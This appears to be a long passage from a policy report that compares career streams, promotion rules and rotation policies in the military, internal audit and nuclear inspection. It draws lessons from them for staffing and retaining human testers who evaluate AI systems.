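With the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986, Congress tried to make joint posts attractive without separating the officers in them from everyone else. In a joint post, an officer works with members of the other services, for instance on the Joint Staff in the Pentagon or at a regional command. Ambitious officers had avoided these posts because their own service still decided their promotions and tended to reward work done for that service.

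The Act made joint duty a normal requirement for becoming a general or admiral. It also introduced promotion parity, a rule that people in a given kind of post must be promoted at least as often as a comparison group. Services were to promote officers from the Joint Staff at least as often as those from their own headquarters, and officers in most other joint posts at least as often as their officers on average. Promotion boards considering these officers had to include an officer serving in a joint post, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs reviewed the results. To stop officers from leaving joint posts as soon as they had earned credit for joint duty, the Act required most of them to stay for three and a half years, which Congress soon reduced to three.

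The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in 2002 that the services were promoting more generals and admirals with joint experience than before. But the Pentagon had waived the joint experience requirement for one in four of the officers promoted to those ranks in 2001. It had also failed to fill 311 critical posts, more than a third of the total, with qualified joint specialists, and only a third of officers in joint posts had completed the full joint education programme. Fifteen years after the Act, requiring joint duty for the top ranks had evidently made officers more willing to do it, but had not produced enough specialists.

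Parity in promotion rates is hard to interpret because a service chooses which officers it sends to joint posts. Suppose, as an invented example, that a service promotes 70 percent of all its majors and 75 percent of those in joint posts, which meets the rule. If the majors it sent were unusually able, and 85 percent of them would have been promoted from ordinary jobs, joint duty still lowered their promotion rate by ten percentage points. The joint posts gained good people, which was the purpose of the rule, but those officers would have had a better chance of promotion if they had refused.

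Parity would also be an unreliable safeguard for a group as small as military AI testers. A fair board that gave each of ten testers a 70 percent chance of promotion would still promote five or fewer about 15 percent of the time. A biased board that gave each tester only a 50 percent chance would still promote seven or more, and so meet the rule, about 17 percent of the time. Combining several years of results would help, but a tester passed over in the first year might have left by the time anyone noticed a pattern.

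The rule for generals and admirals is easier to enforce because it applies to individuals. A similar rule for AI would require anyone running a large military AI programme to have spent two or three years testing such systems. This would bring ambitious officers into testing, but many testers would then hope to work next for the programme offices whose systems they were judging.

### The acquisition workforce and its minimum tenures

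The people who develop, buy and test weapons received something closer to a complete career stream. In the Defense Acquisition Workforce Improvement Act of 1990, Congress told the Pentagon to identify these jobs, set education and experience requirements for them, and create an acquisition corps for senior staff. Officers in the corps were to be promoted at a rate no lower than that of officers in their service's main branches.

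The Act also required people in critical posts to stay for at least three years, and managers of major programmes to stay for about four years or until the programme reached a milestone. These rules were meant to keep people in their jobs long enough to learn them and be held accountable for the results.

The services often moved programme managers sooner than Pentagon policy allowed. In 39 major programmes started since March 2001, GAO found that development had lasted 37 months on average so far, while the average manager had stayed about 17 months, less than half the required time. Some of those managers were still in post when GAO counted, so their final tenures would have been longer, but the programmes had plainly gone through managers quickly. A manager who stayed four years in one job would have had fewer varied postings to show a promotion board, so she and her superiors both had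 a reason to seek an exception.

The stream also lost its senior posts. In 2007 a commission led by Jacques Gansler, a former head of Pentagon acquisition, examined contracting failures in Iraq and Afghanistan. It reported that the Army had had five generals in contracting posts in 1990 and now had none, so young contracting officers could see that their specialty no longer led to the rank of general. The commission asked for ten new posts for generals and admirals, and Congress authorised additional posts.

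At first the law mostly applied new requirements to people already doing the work. It exempted many staff with ten years of experience from the education standards. Substantial growth came later and required funding. According to GAO, the acquisition workforce grew by about a fifth between 2008 and 2015, to roughly 153,000, partly because the Pentagon hired new people and turned contractors' work into government jobs.

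The acquisition workforce is the older stream most relevant to oversight, because testing is one of its recognised fields. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), an expert committee's study of the Air Force and Space Force, describes the field as including people who test systems during development, run test ranges, or check whether a system works in realistic operations. The Pentagon's acquisition university has created extra credentials for these testing staff, including one in testing AI.

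But this arrangement puts testers in the same stream as the managers whose programmes they test. An officer who reports that a drone's software is not ready may find the programme manager's friends on her next promotion board, or need a job in his office. The stream protects her from infantry officers who do not understand testing, but acquisition officers who dislike her findings can still harm her career.

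### Foreign area officers and the Army's functional areas

Foreign area officers learn a region's language and politics so they can advise commanders or work in embassies. Their Army training takes about three years and includes language school, a university degree and time living in the region. For much of the programme's history, the Army expected these officers to follow a dual track, alternating between regional work and their original branch, such as infantry or artillery.

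Dual-track officers stay in touch with ordinary soldiers, but they have to compete for promotion with colleagues who never left. For example, one infantry officer might spend all eight years before a promotion board in infantry jobs, while another spends three in training and two in an embassy, leaving three for infantry work. A board looking for the best infantry officer will probably choose the first, even if the second did excellent work in the embassy.

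In the late 1990s the Army moved to a single career track for officers in "functional areas", the specialties outside its main branches. Officers chose or were assigned a career field at about the time they became majors, and from then on they worked and competed for promotion within it. This also helped the combat branches, because fewer majors needed a turn in the most important battalion jobs and those who remained could hold them for longer.

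The Navy also uses a single track for its foreign area officers, while the Marine Corps has kept a dual track. The Marine Corps is small, and its regional specialists can fill ordinary posts when it has no embassy job for them. But a Marine who returns to an artillery unit for three years may lose much of her Arabic.

Auditors have published much less about promotion and retention in the functional areas than about joint duty. Simply comparing promotion rates before and after the change would not isolate its effect, because the Army revised its promotion system for everyone at the same time. After 2001, the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq also increased the Army's demand for regional specialists and for majors in general.

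AI testing would suit a single track better than regional work does in one respect, because testing methods may change faster than languages. An officer who leaves testing for three years may return to find that the methods she knew are obsolete. But she also needs some recent experience of operations to know what could go wrong in the field. A stream could provide this through short attachments to combat units, without making her compete to command them.

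### Cyber branches and assignment pay

The Army created a cyber branch in September 2014, its first new branch since special forces in 1987. Cyber work had previously depended largely on officers from signals and intelligence, who might spend three years learning to attack or defend networks and then return to their own branches. The new branch let officers, warrant officers and enlisted soldiers stay in cyber work. It began with transfers, then brought in new lieutenants from West Point and university training programmes, as well as a few civilians with technical experience.

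The Navy waited much longer to create separate cyber careers, and did so only after Congress told it to. Until then, its network operators belonged to the cryptology community, whose main work is intercepting signals. In 2023 it renamed an existing enlisted occupation "cyber warfare technician" and created a matching specialty for officers, but these changes did not immediately give it more skilled operators.

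The services also use assignment pay, an extra monthly sum that lasts only while someone holds a particular job. For enlisted personnel, standard special duty pay has ranged from $75 to $450 a month. Even the top rate adds only $5,400 a year, which will not keep someone with a good offer from a technology company. It may still stop a skilled operator from moving to a desk job elsewhere in the same force, because she would lose the assignment pay, whereas she would keep a general retention bonus.

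GAO's December 2022 report on military cyber staff found that neither separate careers nor extra pay had removed the shortages. Most of the cyber career fields it examined had at least 80 percent of their authorised staff between 2017 and 2021, but some gaps persisted. The services were spending at least $160 million a year on retention bonuses. Several services did not track staffing by specific job, so they could report a nearly full career field without knowing whether they were short of its most skilled operators.

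Retaining people after training was a particular weakness. Preparing someone for one of the most advanced operator jobs took a year or more and cost between $220,000 and $500,000. The Navy and Air Force required three years of service in return, but the Marine Corps had no such requirement for this training and the Army had not clearly defined its own. Without a clear requirement, a service can lose its investment when trained operators leave, even if its career path is well designed.

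Some Air Force cyber officers also objected that promotion generally moved them into management. In interviews for a 2019 RAND report, they asked for a way to stay in technical work. The Air Force later tried to offer this by bringing back warrant officers, which it had stopped appointing in 1959. These are technical specialists who rank between enlisted personnel and commissioned officers. Cohen (2024) reported in *Air Force eyes picking first cyber warrant officer cohort this summer* that warrant officers could bridge gaps between narrow specialties such as battlefield communications and network defence. More than 400 people applied for the first 78 places.

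That response shows that many airmen wanted a technical career, but it doesn't show that the Air Force gained technical staff, since the applicants were already serving. It will take several years to find out whether the new rank makes more of them stay.

Some people in cyber branches do work that resembles oversight, such as attacking the military's own networks to find weaknesses. They share training and a promotion path with people who attack foreign networks, which helps because an experienced attacker knows where to look for flaws. But if promotion boards value successful operations against an enemy more than an embarrassing report on a friendly system, able people will prefer the operations.

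### Careers in military safety

Safety officers in military aviation face the problem that separate streams are supposed to solve. In a US Navy squadron, the safety department head is usually a lieutenant commander, equal in rank to a major. According to a 2023 opinion article from the U.S. Naval Institute, an independent professional association, ambitious officers do not want to be in that job at the wrong time.

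Officers typically run the safety department before moving on to run operations or maintenance. They want to be in one of those later jobs when they receive the report that ranks them against their peers, because an officer ranked first while running operations is on the path to commanding a squadron, while one who receives the report as head of safety is unlikely to be chosen. The safety job therefore tends to go to someone with less experience, who has a strong reason to leave it quickly.

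The article proposes making the safety post equal to the other two, or giving it to people who have already run operations or maintenance. This would make safety a normal step towards command instead of a separate stream. A future commander would learn how accidents happen, and her colleagues would know that she might soon outrank them. But she would also know that the squadron commander whose risky habits she should report writes the appraisal that decides her career.

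To help boards compare safety officers, the article suggests counting outputs such as hazard reports filed and safety articles written, and surveying the squadron's culture. Counting hazard reports would have the same weakness as paying AI testers for each flaw they find, because an officer could raise the count by filing dozens of reports on minor hazards such as slippery floors.

Congress set up the National Commission on Military Aviation Safety after a series of crashes. Its members visited more than 200 organisations and spoke to thousands of people. The commission's *Report to the President and the Congress of the United States* (2020) concluded that the services gave pilots and mechanics extra duties unrelated to aviation and valued those duties more than their main jobs when deciding promotions. One Air Force officer described an instructor pilot who was trying to get a forklift licence.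 Experience was declining as a result, and skilled people were leaving.

This finding is about people who fly and repair aircraft, so it is only indirect evidence about safety specialists. But it shows that having a formal occupation does not ensure that specialists are rewarded for their specialist work. Pilots have had their own career paths for a century, with good pay and plenty of senior posts, and boards could still reward them for work other than flying.

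The commission recommended a Joint Safety Council, led by safety officials from the services and reporting to the deputy defence secretary. In December 2021, Congress ordered the Pentagon to create one. The following June, after five crashes in ten days, Government Executive's *As More Aviation Accidents Pile Up, Key Safety Recommendations Remain Undone* (2022) reported that no top Pentagon leader yet had the job of helping lower-level safety officials prevent accidents. A council could give safety specialists a few senior posts to aim for, but it would not change how a squadron commander ranks them.

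### AI testing staff and the 2025 cuts

Several speakers told the National Academies committee behind a 2023 report that the Air Force had no count of its people with general AI skills or of those who could test AI. GAO reported in December 2023 that the Pentagon as a whole had not formally defined or identified its AI workforce.

The committee wanted the Air Force to begin with a survey, then give people with AI testing skills a formal specialty code, track them throughout their careers, and avoid putting them in unrelated jobs unless they needed broader experience for senior posts. This goes further than the 2021 skill codes because it would restrict where the service could send these people. The committee did not propose a separate promotion competition, so the plan is still less than a full stream.

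For promotion, the committee suggested using a 2018 law that lets a service temporarily give a higher rank to officers with scarce skills. A captain testing a targeting system could become a temporary major, which might help her get answers from the officers who run the programme. But she generally keeps the rank only while she holds the post, so she becomes more dependent on any superiors who can move her.

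The existing head of AI testing had too little authority. Since 2022, the Air Force colonel commanding the 96th Operations Group had held the job as a second duty. The committee thought the appointment was a good step but recommended a full champion for AI testing, either a general or a civilian of similar rank, with the power to make changes across both services. A post at that level would also show junior testers that their work could lead to a senior position.

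The committee did not expect the Air Force to build an AI testing workforce fast enough over the next five years, so most of the first specialists would have to come from within the service. It suggested moving skilled people from other jobs, asking existing testers to volunteer for training, and hiring contractors. Scholarships in return for service could bring in new people later. The committee also wanted some testers placed in combat units, because AI systems may behave differently in operations than in a laboratory, and frequent software updates need frequent testing.

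In May 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees tests of whether major weapons work in realistic conditions. Congress created the office in 1983 because it did not trust the services to judge their own programmes, and its director reports directly to the defence secretary. Hegseth told the office to shrink from 94 people to 46 (30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader) and to end its contractor support. He argued that much of its work was redundant or not required by law, and expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year.

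The office oversaw roughly 250 programmes. That was fewer than three per person with 94 staff, and would be more than five with 46 if the number of programmes stayed the same. The loss of contractors probably mattered as much, because they did much of the technical analysis. The cut came six months after the office issued a manual on testing AI and autonomous systems in realistic operations, and it left fewer people to check whether the services followed the manual.

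The services still had their own test organisations, but a service's testers work for the same leaders who want the weapon. The central office's staff had an independent reporting line to the defence secretary, but it did not protect them from the secretary himself. Hegseth's defenders could reasonably say that a second layer of testers delays weapons without always improving them.

A career stream would have helped the officers affected more than the civilians. An officer with a permanent specialty in testing would normally move to another test post when her office shrank and could still compete for promotion, while a civilian whose post disappears may have to leave government. The cut also makes testing less attractive to people still choosing a career, because it removes senior posts they might have hoped to reach.

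### The Army's AI officers and proposals for a joint track

The Army created a specialty for AI and machine learning officers, 49B, in October 2025. Serving officers could apply for a transfer during January and early February 2026, and the Army planned to reclassify those it selected by 1 October, according to DefenseScoop's *Army creates AI career field, pathway for officers to join* (2025). It was unclear how many officers the Army wanted, but a strong technical or academic background would help applicants. The Army was also considering a similar path for warrant officers.

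Officers on the U.S. Army's new AI career path will build and use AI rather than oversee it. *Army establishes new AI, machine learning career path for officers* (U.S. Army, 2025) says they will receive graduate-level training and practical experience in building, deploying and maintaining AI systems. It lists faster battlefield decisions, better logistics and support for robots among the purposes, but does not mention testing. Anyone who maintains an AI system has to check that it works, but does so as a member of the team that wants to field it.

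The Army has organised software specialists in a similar way. It created a functional area for software operations with posts for officers and warrant officers, according to *Army Software Factory NCOs Become Warrant Officers*, a report from the military's own news service, DVIDS. In June 2026 a group of sergeants from its software unit graduated as warrant officers after several interviews and a year of training on a development team. An official said that a year earlier the Army had been losing sergeants with these skills to industry. He did not say how many had left before or since, so the claim that they now have a reason to stay is plausible but untested.

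Enlisted people may have the most to gain from such paths. Gehlhaus and colleagues heard that many had taught themselves to program, but that commissioned officers got priority for the few jobs that used the skill. The Navy created an enlisted robotics occupation in 2024. According to *The Pentagon Needs AI Talent, but Can’t Attract & Keep It*, an article from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, only sailors from seven existing occupations could transfer into it, which excluded self-taught programmers in other occupations.

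Officers who pursue AI without a formal career path appear to risk their careers. ARI repeats a remark from a 2021 report that Navy staff who develop AI skills instead of serving in traditional roles become "unpromotable". Gehlhaus and colleagues also found that the services sometimes regarded technical staff less highly than combat staff. Both accounts rest on interviews. Nobody seems to have compared the promotion records of officers who took AI jobs with those of similar officers who did not.

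Informal arrangements also depend heavily on individuals. Gehlhaus and colleagues spoke to a few enthusiasts who had both AI expertise and access to senior leaders. They said they did not know what would happen to their projects after their next move. A formal stream continues after the person who argued for it leaves.

ARI wants every service to have an AI career track for uniformed and civilian staff, with common training and the ability to move between jobs without losing progress towards promotion. Its *America's Military Is Racing to Integrate AI. Does It Have the Talent?* argues that the government needs its own experts to assess commercial AI independently. However, the proposal does not reserve any posts or promotions for testers, so a service could fill the track entirely with people who build and use AI.

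Two provisions in the House's draft defence bill for fiscal 2027 would require civilian acquisition staff to keep up their knowledge of AI, and those in critical posts to demonstrate it in practice rather than with a certificate. ARI describes it as a weakness that the provisions help people who buy and oversee AI but not those who build it. That focus is useful for oversight, but the Pentagon would decide how demanding the standard was, and the provisions would not by themselves improve anyone's promotion prospects.

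A 2026 article from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, proposes another specialty, for soldiers who work with drones and other autonomous systems. The author served with a brigade of the 82nd Airborne Division, where one processor could handle 20 video and sensor feeds at once. Specialists would check the software's most important detections, spot false alarms and notice when an algorithm began to perform badly. This checking is valuable, but it takes place during a battle, after someone else has decided the system is good enough to use.

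### New recruits and relabelled staff

Most of these streams began when the services gave new titles to people they already employed. The Army's space branch, for example, started in June 2026 with existing space operations officers (Terrill, 2026, *Army launches new branch for military space operations*). In October, the Army transferred 600 enlisted soldiers into it (Sampson, 2026, *US Army transfers 600 enlisted soldiers to Space Operations Branch*).

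| Stream | First members | Later source of new people | Covers testing or oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint specialists | Serving officers | None, by design | No |
| Acquisition workforce | Mostly staff already in the jobs | Outside hiring, especially after 2008 | Yes, testing is a recognised field |
| Army foreign area officers | Serving officers | Further transfers | No |
| Army cyber branch | Transfers from other branches | New lieutenants and some civilians | Partly, through teams that attack friendly networks |
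| Army AI officers (49B) | Transfers from other branches | Not announced | Not among the stated duties |
| Army space branch | Serving officers and 600 transferred soldiers | Not announced | No |

Relabelling is useful if promotion boards punish people for specialist work. It can keep good testers who would otherwise have left, and it helps the service know where they are. But it does not create skills, so a government that announces 100 AI testers may only have moved 100 people who were already testing AI part-time. Each transfer also leaves a gap in another unit.

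Gehlhaus and colleagues argued that the Pentagon had more AI talent than its leaders realised, which would make transfers a sensible start. Their data are only weak evidence of talent for testing jobs. They counted 157,000 civilians in 12 occupations likely to include AI staff, but the count also covered purchasing agents, contracting officers and general IT managers, and they could not say how many people had AI skills. In June 2025, the Army recruited several technology executives from outside as reserve lieutenant colonels. DefenseScoop reports that they serve as senior advisers, so they do little to fill full-time testing jobs.

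### Depth, isolation and the shortage of senior posts

The best argument for a testing stream is that it lets officers build up experience. An officer who spends 12 years testing AI will have seen several generations of systems fail, and she can recognise faults that a newcomer would miss. She also has less reason to please a programme manager if testers, rather than his colleagues, decide her next promotion. The evidence that a separate stream improves retention is weaker. GAO's figures on cyber staff show that shortages can continue in a separate branch, but not how much worse they would have been without it.

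A separate stream can also isolate specialists. The Modern War Institute article argues that if they belong to a central organisation, their expertise collects at headquarters, far from the units that need it. Isolation poses a further problem for testers, because a commander who regards them as outsiders may stop telling them about the improvised ways soldiers use a system, and those uses may be the most dangerous.

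Small streams have few senior posts, and simple arithmetic shows how much this matters. If each post lasts *T* years and *E* officers become eligible each year, a stream that wants to promote a fraction *p* of them needs

*E × p × T*

senior posts. Suppose six lieutenant colonels in AI testing become eligible for promotion each year, and colonels hold their posts for three years. To match the usual 50 percent promotion rate, the stream needs nine colonels' posts. If it has only three, one post falls vacant each year and about 17 percent of the candidates succeed. Testers would then have done better to stay in the general competition, unless boards treated them very badly there. Promotion parity would not solve this, because a service cannot promote people into posts that it has not created.

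A service could relieve the shortage by letting testers compete for senior jobs in related fields, such as cyber defence or acquisition, but that would bring back the danger of testers trying to please future employers. It could instead let experienced testers stay majors or lieutenant colonels with rising pay, as the 1980 law already allows to some extent. This has the same weakness as a company's dual ladder, because a major may struggle to get the general who wants the system to listen.

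Pooling testers from all the services would make more senior posts possible. ARI complains that the services are building separate AI careers with no good way to lend people to each other. A joint testing organisation with 15 colonels' posts open to every service could support a proper career, which five services with three posts each could not. But each service would still run its own promotion boards. Congress would have to either give the joint organisation a say in those boards, as it did for joint duty in 1986, or make the organisation's senior jobs civilian, in which case officers would have to leave the forces to take them.

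## What rotating staff costs and what it gains

An officer who tests AI usually leaves after two or three years because her service reassigns her, however well she does the job. This is rotation, the planned movement of staff through a post for a limited time. It differs from turnover, which includes all departures, and from resignation, which the employee chooses. If a fifth of an institute's testers leave each year, they may all be finishing five-year postings on schedule, or many may be quitting in their first year because they dislike the work. Scheduled departures are easier to manage because the institute knows the dates and can recruit successors early.

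Even planned departures disrupt the work. The post may stand empty before a new tester arrives, and she then needs time to learn things her predecessor knew, such as which engineer at a lab can restore a broken connection to a model. She may also inherit a half-built test that only her predecessor understood. But a newcomer may know methods that the existing staff don't, and someone who has worked in several places has more to compare a lab with. She has also had less time to befriend the people she inspects or adopt their assumptions.

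### How much work a short posting loses

A simple formula estimates the cost of learning time and vacancies. Suppose a tester's output rises steadily from nothing to its full level over *r* months, she holds the post for *T* months, and it then stands empty for *v* months. While she is learning she produces half the full output on average, so she loses *r*/2 months of work. If she stays at least *r* months, the share of full output that the post produces is

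*(T − r/2) / (T + v)*

| Length of posting | Six months to learn, four-month vacancy | Six months to learn, one-month vacancy | Twelve months to learn, four-month vacancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 56% | 69% | 38% |
| 24 months | 75% | 84% | 64% |
| 36 months | 83% | 89% | 75% |
| 60 months | 89% | 93% | 84% |

These inputs are assumptions. With six months to learn and a four-month vacancy, extending a posting from one year to two raises output by 19 percentage points, while extending it from two years to five adds only 14. Cutting the vacancy from four months to one raises the output of a two-year posting to 84 percent, about the same as extending the posting to 40 months.

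An institute also saves the salary while a post is empty, so a two-year posting yields 21 months of full output for 24 months' pay, however long the vacancy that follows. Vacancies therefore do the most harm when work has a fixed deadline, such as a model's release.

The formula leaves out the time colleagues spend training each newcomer and the mistakes newcomers make while learning. It assumes that nobody resigns early and that people stop improving after *r* months. It also counts unfinished work as useful. If each research project took eight months and nobody could take over another person's project, a tester on a two-year posting would finish two projects and waste five months on a third. The post's useful output would then fall from 75 percent to 57 percent.

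Other omissions make short postings look worse than they are. The formula leaves out the value of newcomers' fresh knowledge and the possibility that a shorter posting would attract better people.

### Internal auditors who expect to become managers

The best evidence on rotation in oversight jobs comes from internal auditors, who check their own company's accounts and controls. *The Effect of Using the Internal Audit Function as a Management Training* (Messier, Reynolds and colleagues, 2011) reports that over half of companies with an internal audit department use it as a training post, where promising employees spend a short time before becoming managers.

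An auditor who will rotate into management may soon work for the people she is auditing. Eller (2014), in *Can Using the Internal Audit Function as a Training Ground for Management*, cites a hypothetical case from Richard Chambers, then head of the Institute of Internal Auditors. An auditor who is due to move in a year has just found serious problems in the business unit where she most wants to work. If she reports them, she may offend the manager who will decide whether to take her. An auditor who expected to run the unit might instead want to report the problems so that her predecessor would get the blame, but most rotating auditors are too junior to be in that position.

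Eller asked internal auditors how likely an auditor would be to report a fraud to a superior. Some read about a company that used internal audit to train future managers and others about one that did not, and the fraud was worth either 1 percent or 30 percent of the company's net income. Auditors thought a report was less likely when the company was preparing the auditor for management. The size of the fraud did not affect their answers, although they considered the large fraud more serious. The prospect of a management job also made the large fraud seem only about as urgent as the small one.

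The auditors in Eller's experiment strongly agreed that an auditor has a duty to report fraud, whether or not there was a prospect of a management job. Eller concludes that they understood the duty but responded to the incentive. That explanation is incomplete, because those who read about a training post did not expect reporting a large fraud to do the auditor more harm than the other participants expected. All the participants were also answering questions about an imaginary company, and auditors at a real one might behave better or worse.

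A second experiment, *An Experimental Investigation of the Interaction* (Hoos, Messier and colleagues, 2018), tested judgments that are easier to sway than a decision to report fraud. It found that auditors in a training post recommended investments more favourably, as management wanted. Their risk assessments also moved towards management's preferences when they reported to senior management instead of the board's audit committee. The study had only 79 participants, but all were experienced internal auditors. Unexpectedly, auditors gave the audit committee more favourable recommendations than they gave management. Having testers report to a lab's board may therefore not be enough to make them candid.

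Outsiders seem to take the risk seriously. Messier and colleagues found that external auditors, who check a company's accounts for its shareholders, charge more when the company uses internal audit as a training post. They also ran an experiment in which external auditors thought internal auditors at such companies were just as competent but less objective. External auditors presumably charge these companies more because they do more of the checking themselves. This is evidence about the internal auditors' reputation, and not directly about their honesty.

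For *Rotational Internal Audit Programs and Financial Reporting Quality*, Christ, Masli and colleagues (2015) interviewed 11 heads of internal audit and two audit committee chairs about how rotation might affect a company's financial reporting, then tested the ideas on company data. Companies that rotated their internal auditors had significantly worse reporting. The difference was smaller where the internal audit department kept the same leaders or supervisors, where the audit committee oversaw it closely, or where management gave it clear direction.

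Rotation may not have caused the worse reporting. A company that cares little about internal audit might treat it as a training post and also keep poor accounts. Inexperience could also explain part of the difference, since auditors who stay briefly know less about the company's systems. The results on leadership fit that explanation, because a permanent supervisor can catch beginners' mistakes as well as resist pressure from managers.

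Rotation can also make an auditor more influential. Carcello, Eulerich and colleagues (2018), in *The value to management of using the internal audit function*, found that managers rely more on recommendations from auditors in training posts, mainly because they think these auditors have more natural ability. If a lab sent its most promising engineers through safety testing for a year, product teams might likewise listen to them more. But these engineers might also report fewer problems than permanent testers would.

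The Institute of Internal Auditors recommends safeguards for companies that rotate the head of internal audit. According to FM magazine's *Rotation model presents a challenge to internal audit independence*, the audit committee should help choose and evaluate the person, and look closely at how well the department audits the area she came from and expects to return to. A lab could go further and bar a tester from joining any product team whose model she had tested in the past year. This rule would be easy to apply in a company with dozens of products but harder in a frontier lab, where most teams work on the same few models.

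### Term limits for nuclear inspectors

Since 1978, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed "resident inspectors" full time at power plants, and it has repeatedly adjusted how long an inspector may stay at one plant. The inspectors live nearby and see the plant's staff every day, so the NRC and Congress worried that they would lose their objectivity.

Callan (1997), in *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity*, describes how the NRC changed its limit on how long resident inspectors can stay at one site. The limit began at three years and rose to five in 1981. The NRC dropped the fixed limit in 1984 and restored the five-year limit in 1988. It then planned to raise the limit to seven years, partly to save $1.75 million in relocation costs. In September 2025 the commissioners raised it to ten years because they still had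 difficulty filling the posts, according to *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2025).

Forced moves can drive away experienced people. GAO's 1983 report *NRC Needs Alternative To Mandatory Relocation For Maintaining Objectivity Of Resident Inspectors* quotes an NRC official on the losses after the agency began moving inspectors from regional offices to plants. Annual losses of reactor inspectors rose from 3.5 percent to 17 percent, and most of those who left were regional inspectors who had received notice of a move or expected one. An inspector who moved could also expect to lose about $7,700, because federal allowances did not cover the full cost.

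Residents told GAO that they needed one to two years to get to know a plant. Some said that after a couple of years they began to see patterns in isolated faults they had noticed early on, and that these patterns revealed deeper problems. According to FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*, the NRC now takes an average of 148 days to hire someone. With 18 months to learn and a five-month vacancy, the formula gives 66 percent of full output for a three-year posting, 78 percent for five years, 84 percent for seven and 89 percent for ten. Extending a posting from seven years to ten therefore adds less than half as much as extending it from three to five. These figures are probably too low, since an inspector who arrives from another plant already knows most of the job.

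A longer limit also has no effect on people who leave before reaching it, as many inspectors evidently did. If every inspector had stayed exactly five years, the average inspector would have been about two and a half years into a posting. In November 1997, Callan found averages of 1.4 years for residents and 2.1 for senior residents. In the previous financial year, 39 inspectors, or 22 percent, had left the programme, twice the rate of three years earlier. Of these, 22 took other jobs in the NRC and 17 left the agency, only one of them to retire.

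The longer limit may do more for recruitment. Hanson (2025), in *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042*, argued that making inspectors move at least every seven years made the posts harder to fill. The commissioners also decided to let inspectors work from home for up to three years at the end of a posting, so that their families don't have to move immediately.

The NRC pays inspectors both to stay and to move. A 2026 job advert mentions a possible retention payment of 15 percent of salary for each completed year. Inspectors may also receive 15 to 25 percent of their pay when they move to, between or from resident posts, or 30 to 50 percent for some locations. On an illustrative salary of $140,000, the retention payment would be $21,000 for each completed year, and the relocation payment could reach $70,000. An AI institute that asked people to change cities for a two-year post would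 have to compensate them for similar costs, but would get far fewer years of work in return.

### Whether inspectors lose their objectivity

Term limits make sense only if inspectors become too friendly with the companies they inspect, and the NRC has little evidence of this. In 1983, GAO found that the agency had not identified loss of objectivity as a significant problem, though its tests for this were limited. One inspector had compromised himself by accepting free tickets from a power company employee, but he worked from a regional office, not at a plant. Canada had kept resident inspectors at its plants for about 20 years without making them move, and its regulator had found no loss of objectivity.

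NRC's *Benchmarking* compares the NRC's rules with those of other American agencies. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees nuclear weapons sites, dropped its three-to-five-year guideline in 2022 because it thought keeping posts filled mattered more. The Department of Energy has no limit for the staff who oversee its facilities, and most of them stay at one site for their whole careers. None of the agencies was worried about objectivity. But an agency is a poor judge of whether its inspectors have become lenient, because a lenient inspector draws few complaints and leaves a tidy record. A better test would be to compare what inspectors find in their last year with what their successors find in their first.

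Newcomers are not always stricter either. A study of rules that make companies change their external auditors, reported by the University of Illinois (2015), found that a sceptical mindset improved auditors' work when they stayed with a client, but that the benefit disappeared or even reversed when they rotated. Governments have justified these rules partly by saying that new auditors will be more sceptical. An institute that rotates its testers therefore cannot assume that new, sceptical testers will produce better tests.

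Rotation rules can affect public trust even if inspectors behave well. In 2024 the NRC introduced a process for exceptions to the seven-year limit, but another of its manuals still described the limit as firm. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) found that such inconsistencies could make the agency look less impartial and create the appearance of a conflict of interest. The NRC responded by removing the firm limit from the manual. Its staff later recommended a ten-year limit, arguing that the agency had enough other ways to detect a loss of objectivity.

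GAO had suggested several of these other ways in 1983. A regional office could change an inspector's supervisor every three years, have supervisors visit each month, or send the inspector to another plant for about two weeks. Most of the 21 residents GAO interviewed liked the idea of visiting another plant. One pointed out that judging a plant's cleanliness is subjective, and that seeing other plants would show him how his own compared.

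NRC (2026) now requires resident inspectors at nuclear fuel facilities to spend at least one week a year inspecting another site. It also aims for about three months of overlap between an inspector and her successor. This means paying two people for one post during that time, but it preserves the outgoing inspector's knowledge. Evaluators embedded in AI labs would be in a similar position, and could swap labs for two weeks a year while keeping their main posting. The labs would have to agree to admit someone who normally works inside a competitor.

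### Limited terms at the IAEA

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, limits how long its staff stay for different reasons. Its *Professional staff* page says that professionals usually start with a three-year contract and normally stay no more than seven years. The agency wants a steady supply of new knowledge, and it wants member states to benefit from the expertise their nationals bring home. It does not mention the risk of inspectors becoming too close to the countries they inspect. *Nuclear Safeguards Inspector (P3)* (2025), an IAEA job advert, offered the usual three-year contract.

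Outside reviewers have said that the limit has made it harder for the IAEA to build an experienced inspectorate. In 2005, GAO recommended that the US State Department work with the agency to correct personnel practices that were hurting its ability to recruit and keep critical safeguards staff. The agency does make exceptions to the limit, and the UN Joint Inspection Unit (2012) recommended that it be more open about how it grants long-term appointments. An employer that makes exceptions can keep someone it can't replace, but staff who hope for an exception may avoid annoying the managers who grant it.

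The benefit to member states depends on what people do after they return. Brookhaven National Laboratory interviewed former IAEA employees who had gone back to the United States. Most had returned smoothly and stayed in the workforce, but several were irritated that their new jobs made little use of their safeguards expertise. A government that sends a researcher to an AI institute for two years could similarly waste her experience if it has no suitable job for her when she returns.

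### Turnover in the British civil service

British civil servants change jobs often, even without a policy of rotating them. In *Moving On* (2019), the Institute for Government, a London think tank, estimated that excessive turnover cost the civil service between £36 million and £74 million a year in recruitment, training and lost productivity. With more than 400,000 civil servants, that is less than £200 each. The think tank was more concerned about the harm to projects and policies when the people who understood them left, which is much harder to estimate in pounds.

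Pay explains much of this movement. A British civil servant who stays in one post usually gets only small rises, so the easiest way to earn more is to apply for another job, often in another department. Because these departures are unscheduled, managers can't plan for them as they could for rotations. A government could reduce turnover by paying people more as they gain experience in a post. AISI's technical allowance already lets it offer several levels of pay to people who remain researchers, so its staff have less reason to leave to earn more.

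### Two-year posts in AI testing

AISI has nevertheless given many of its senior staff fixed terms. The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* lists 15 appointments that the institute reported between April and October 2025, all for 24 months. The appointees included the heads of testing and alignment, the chief information security officer, and several software and research engineers.

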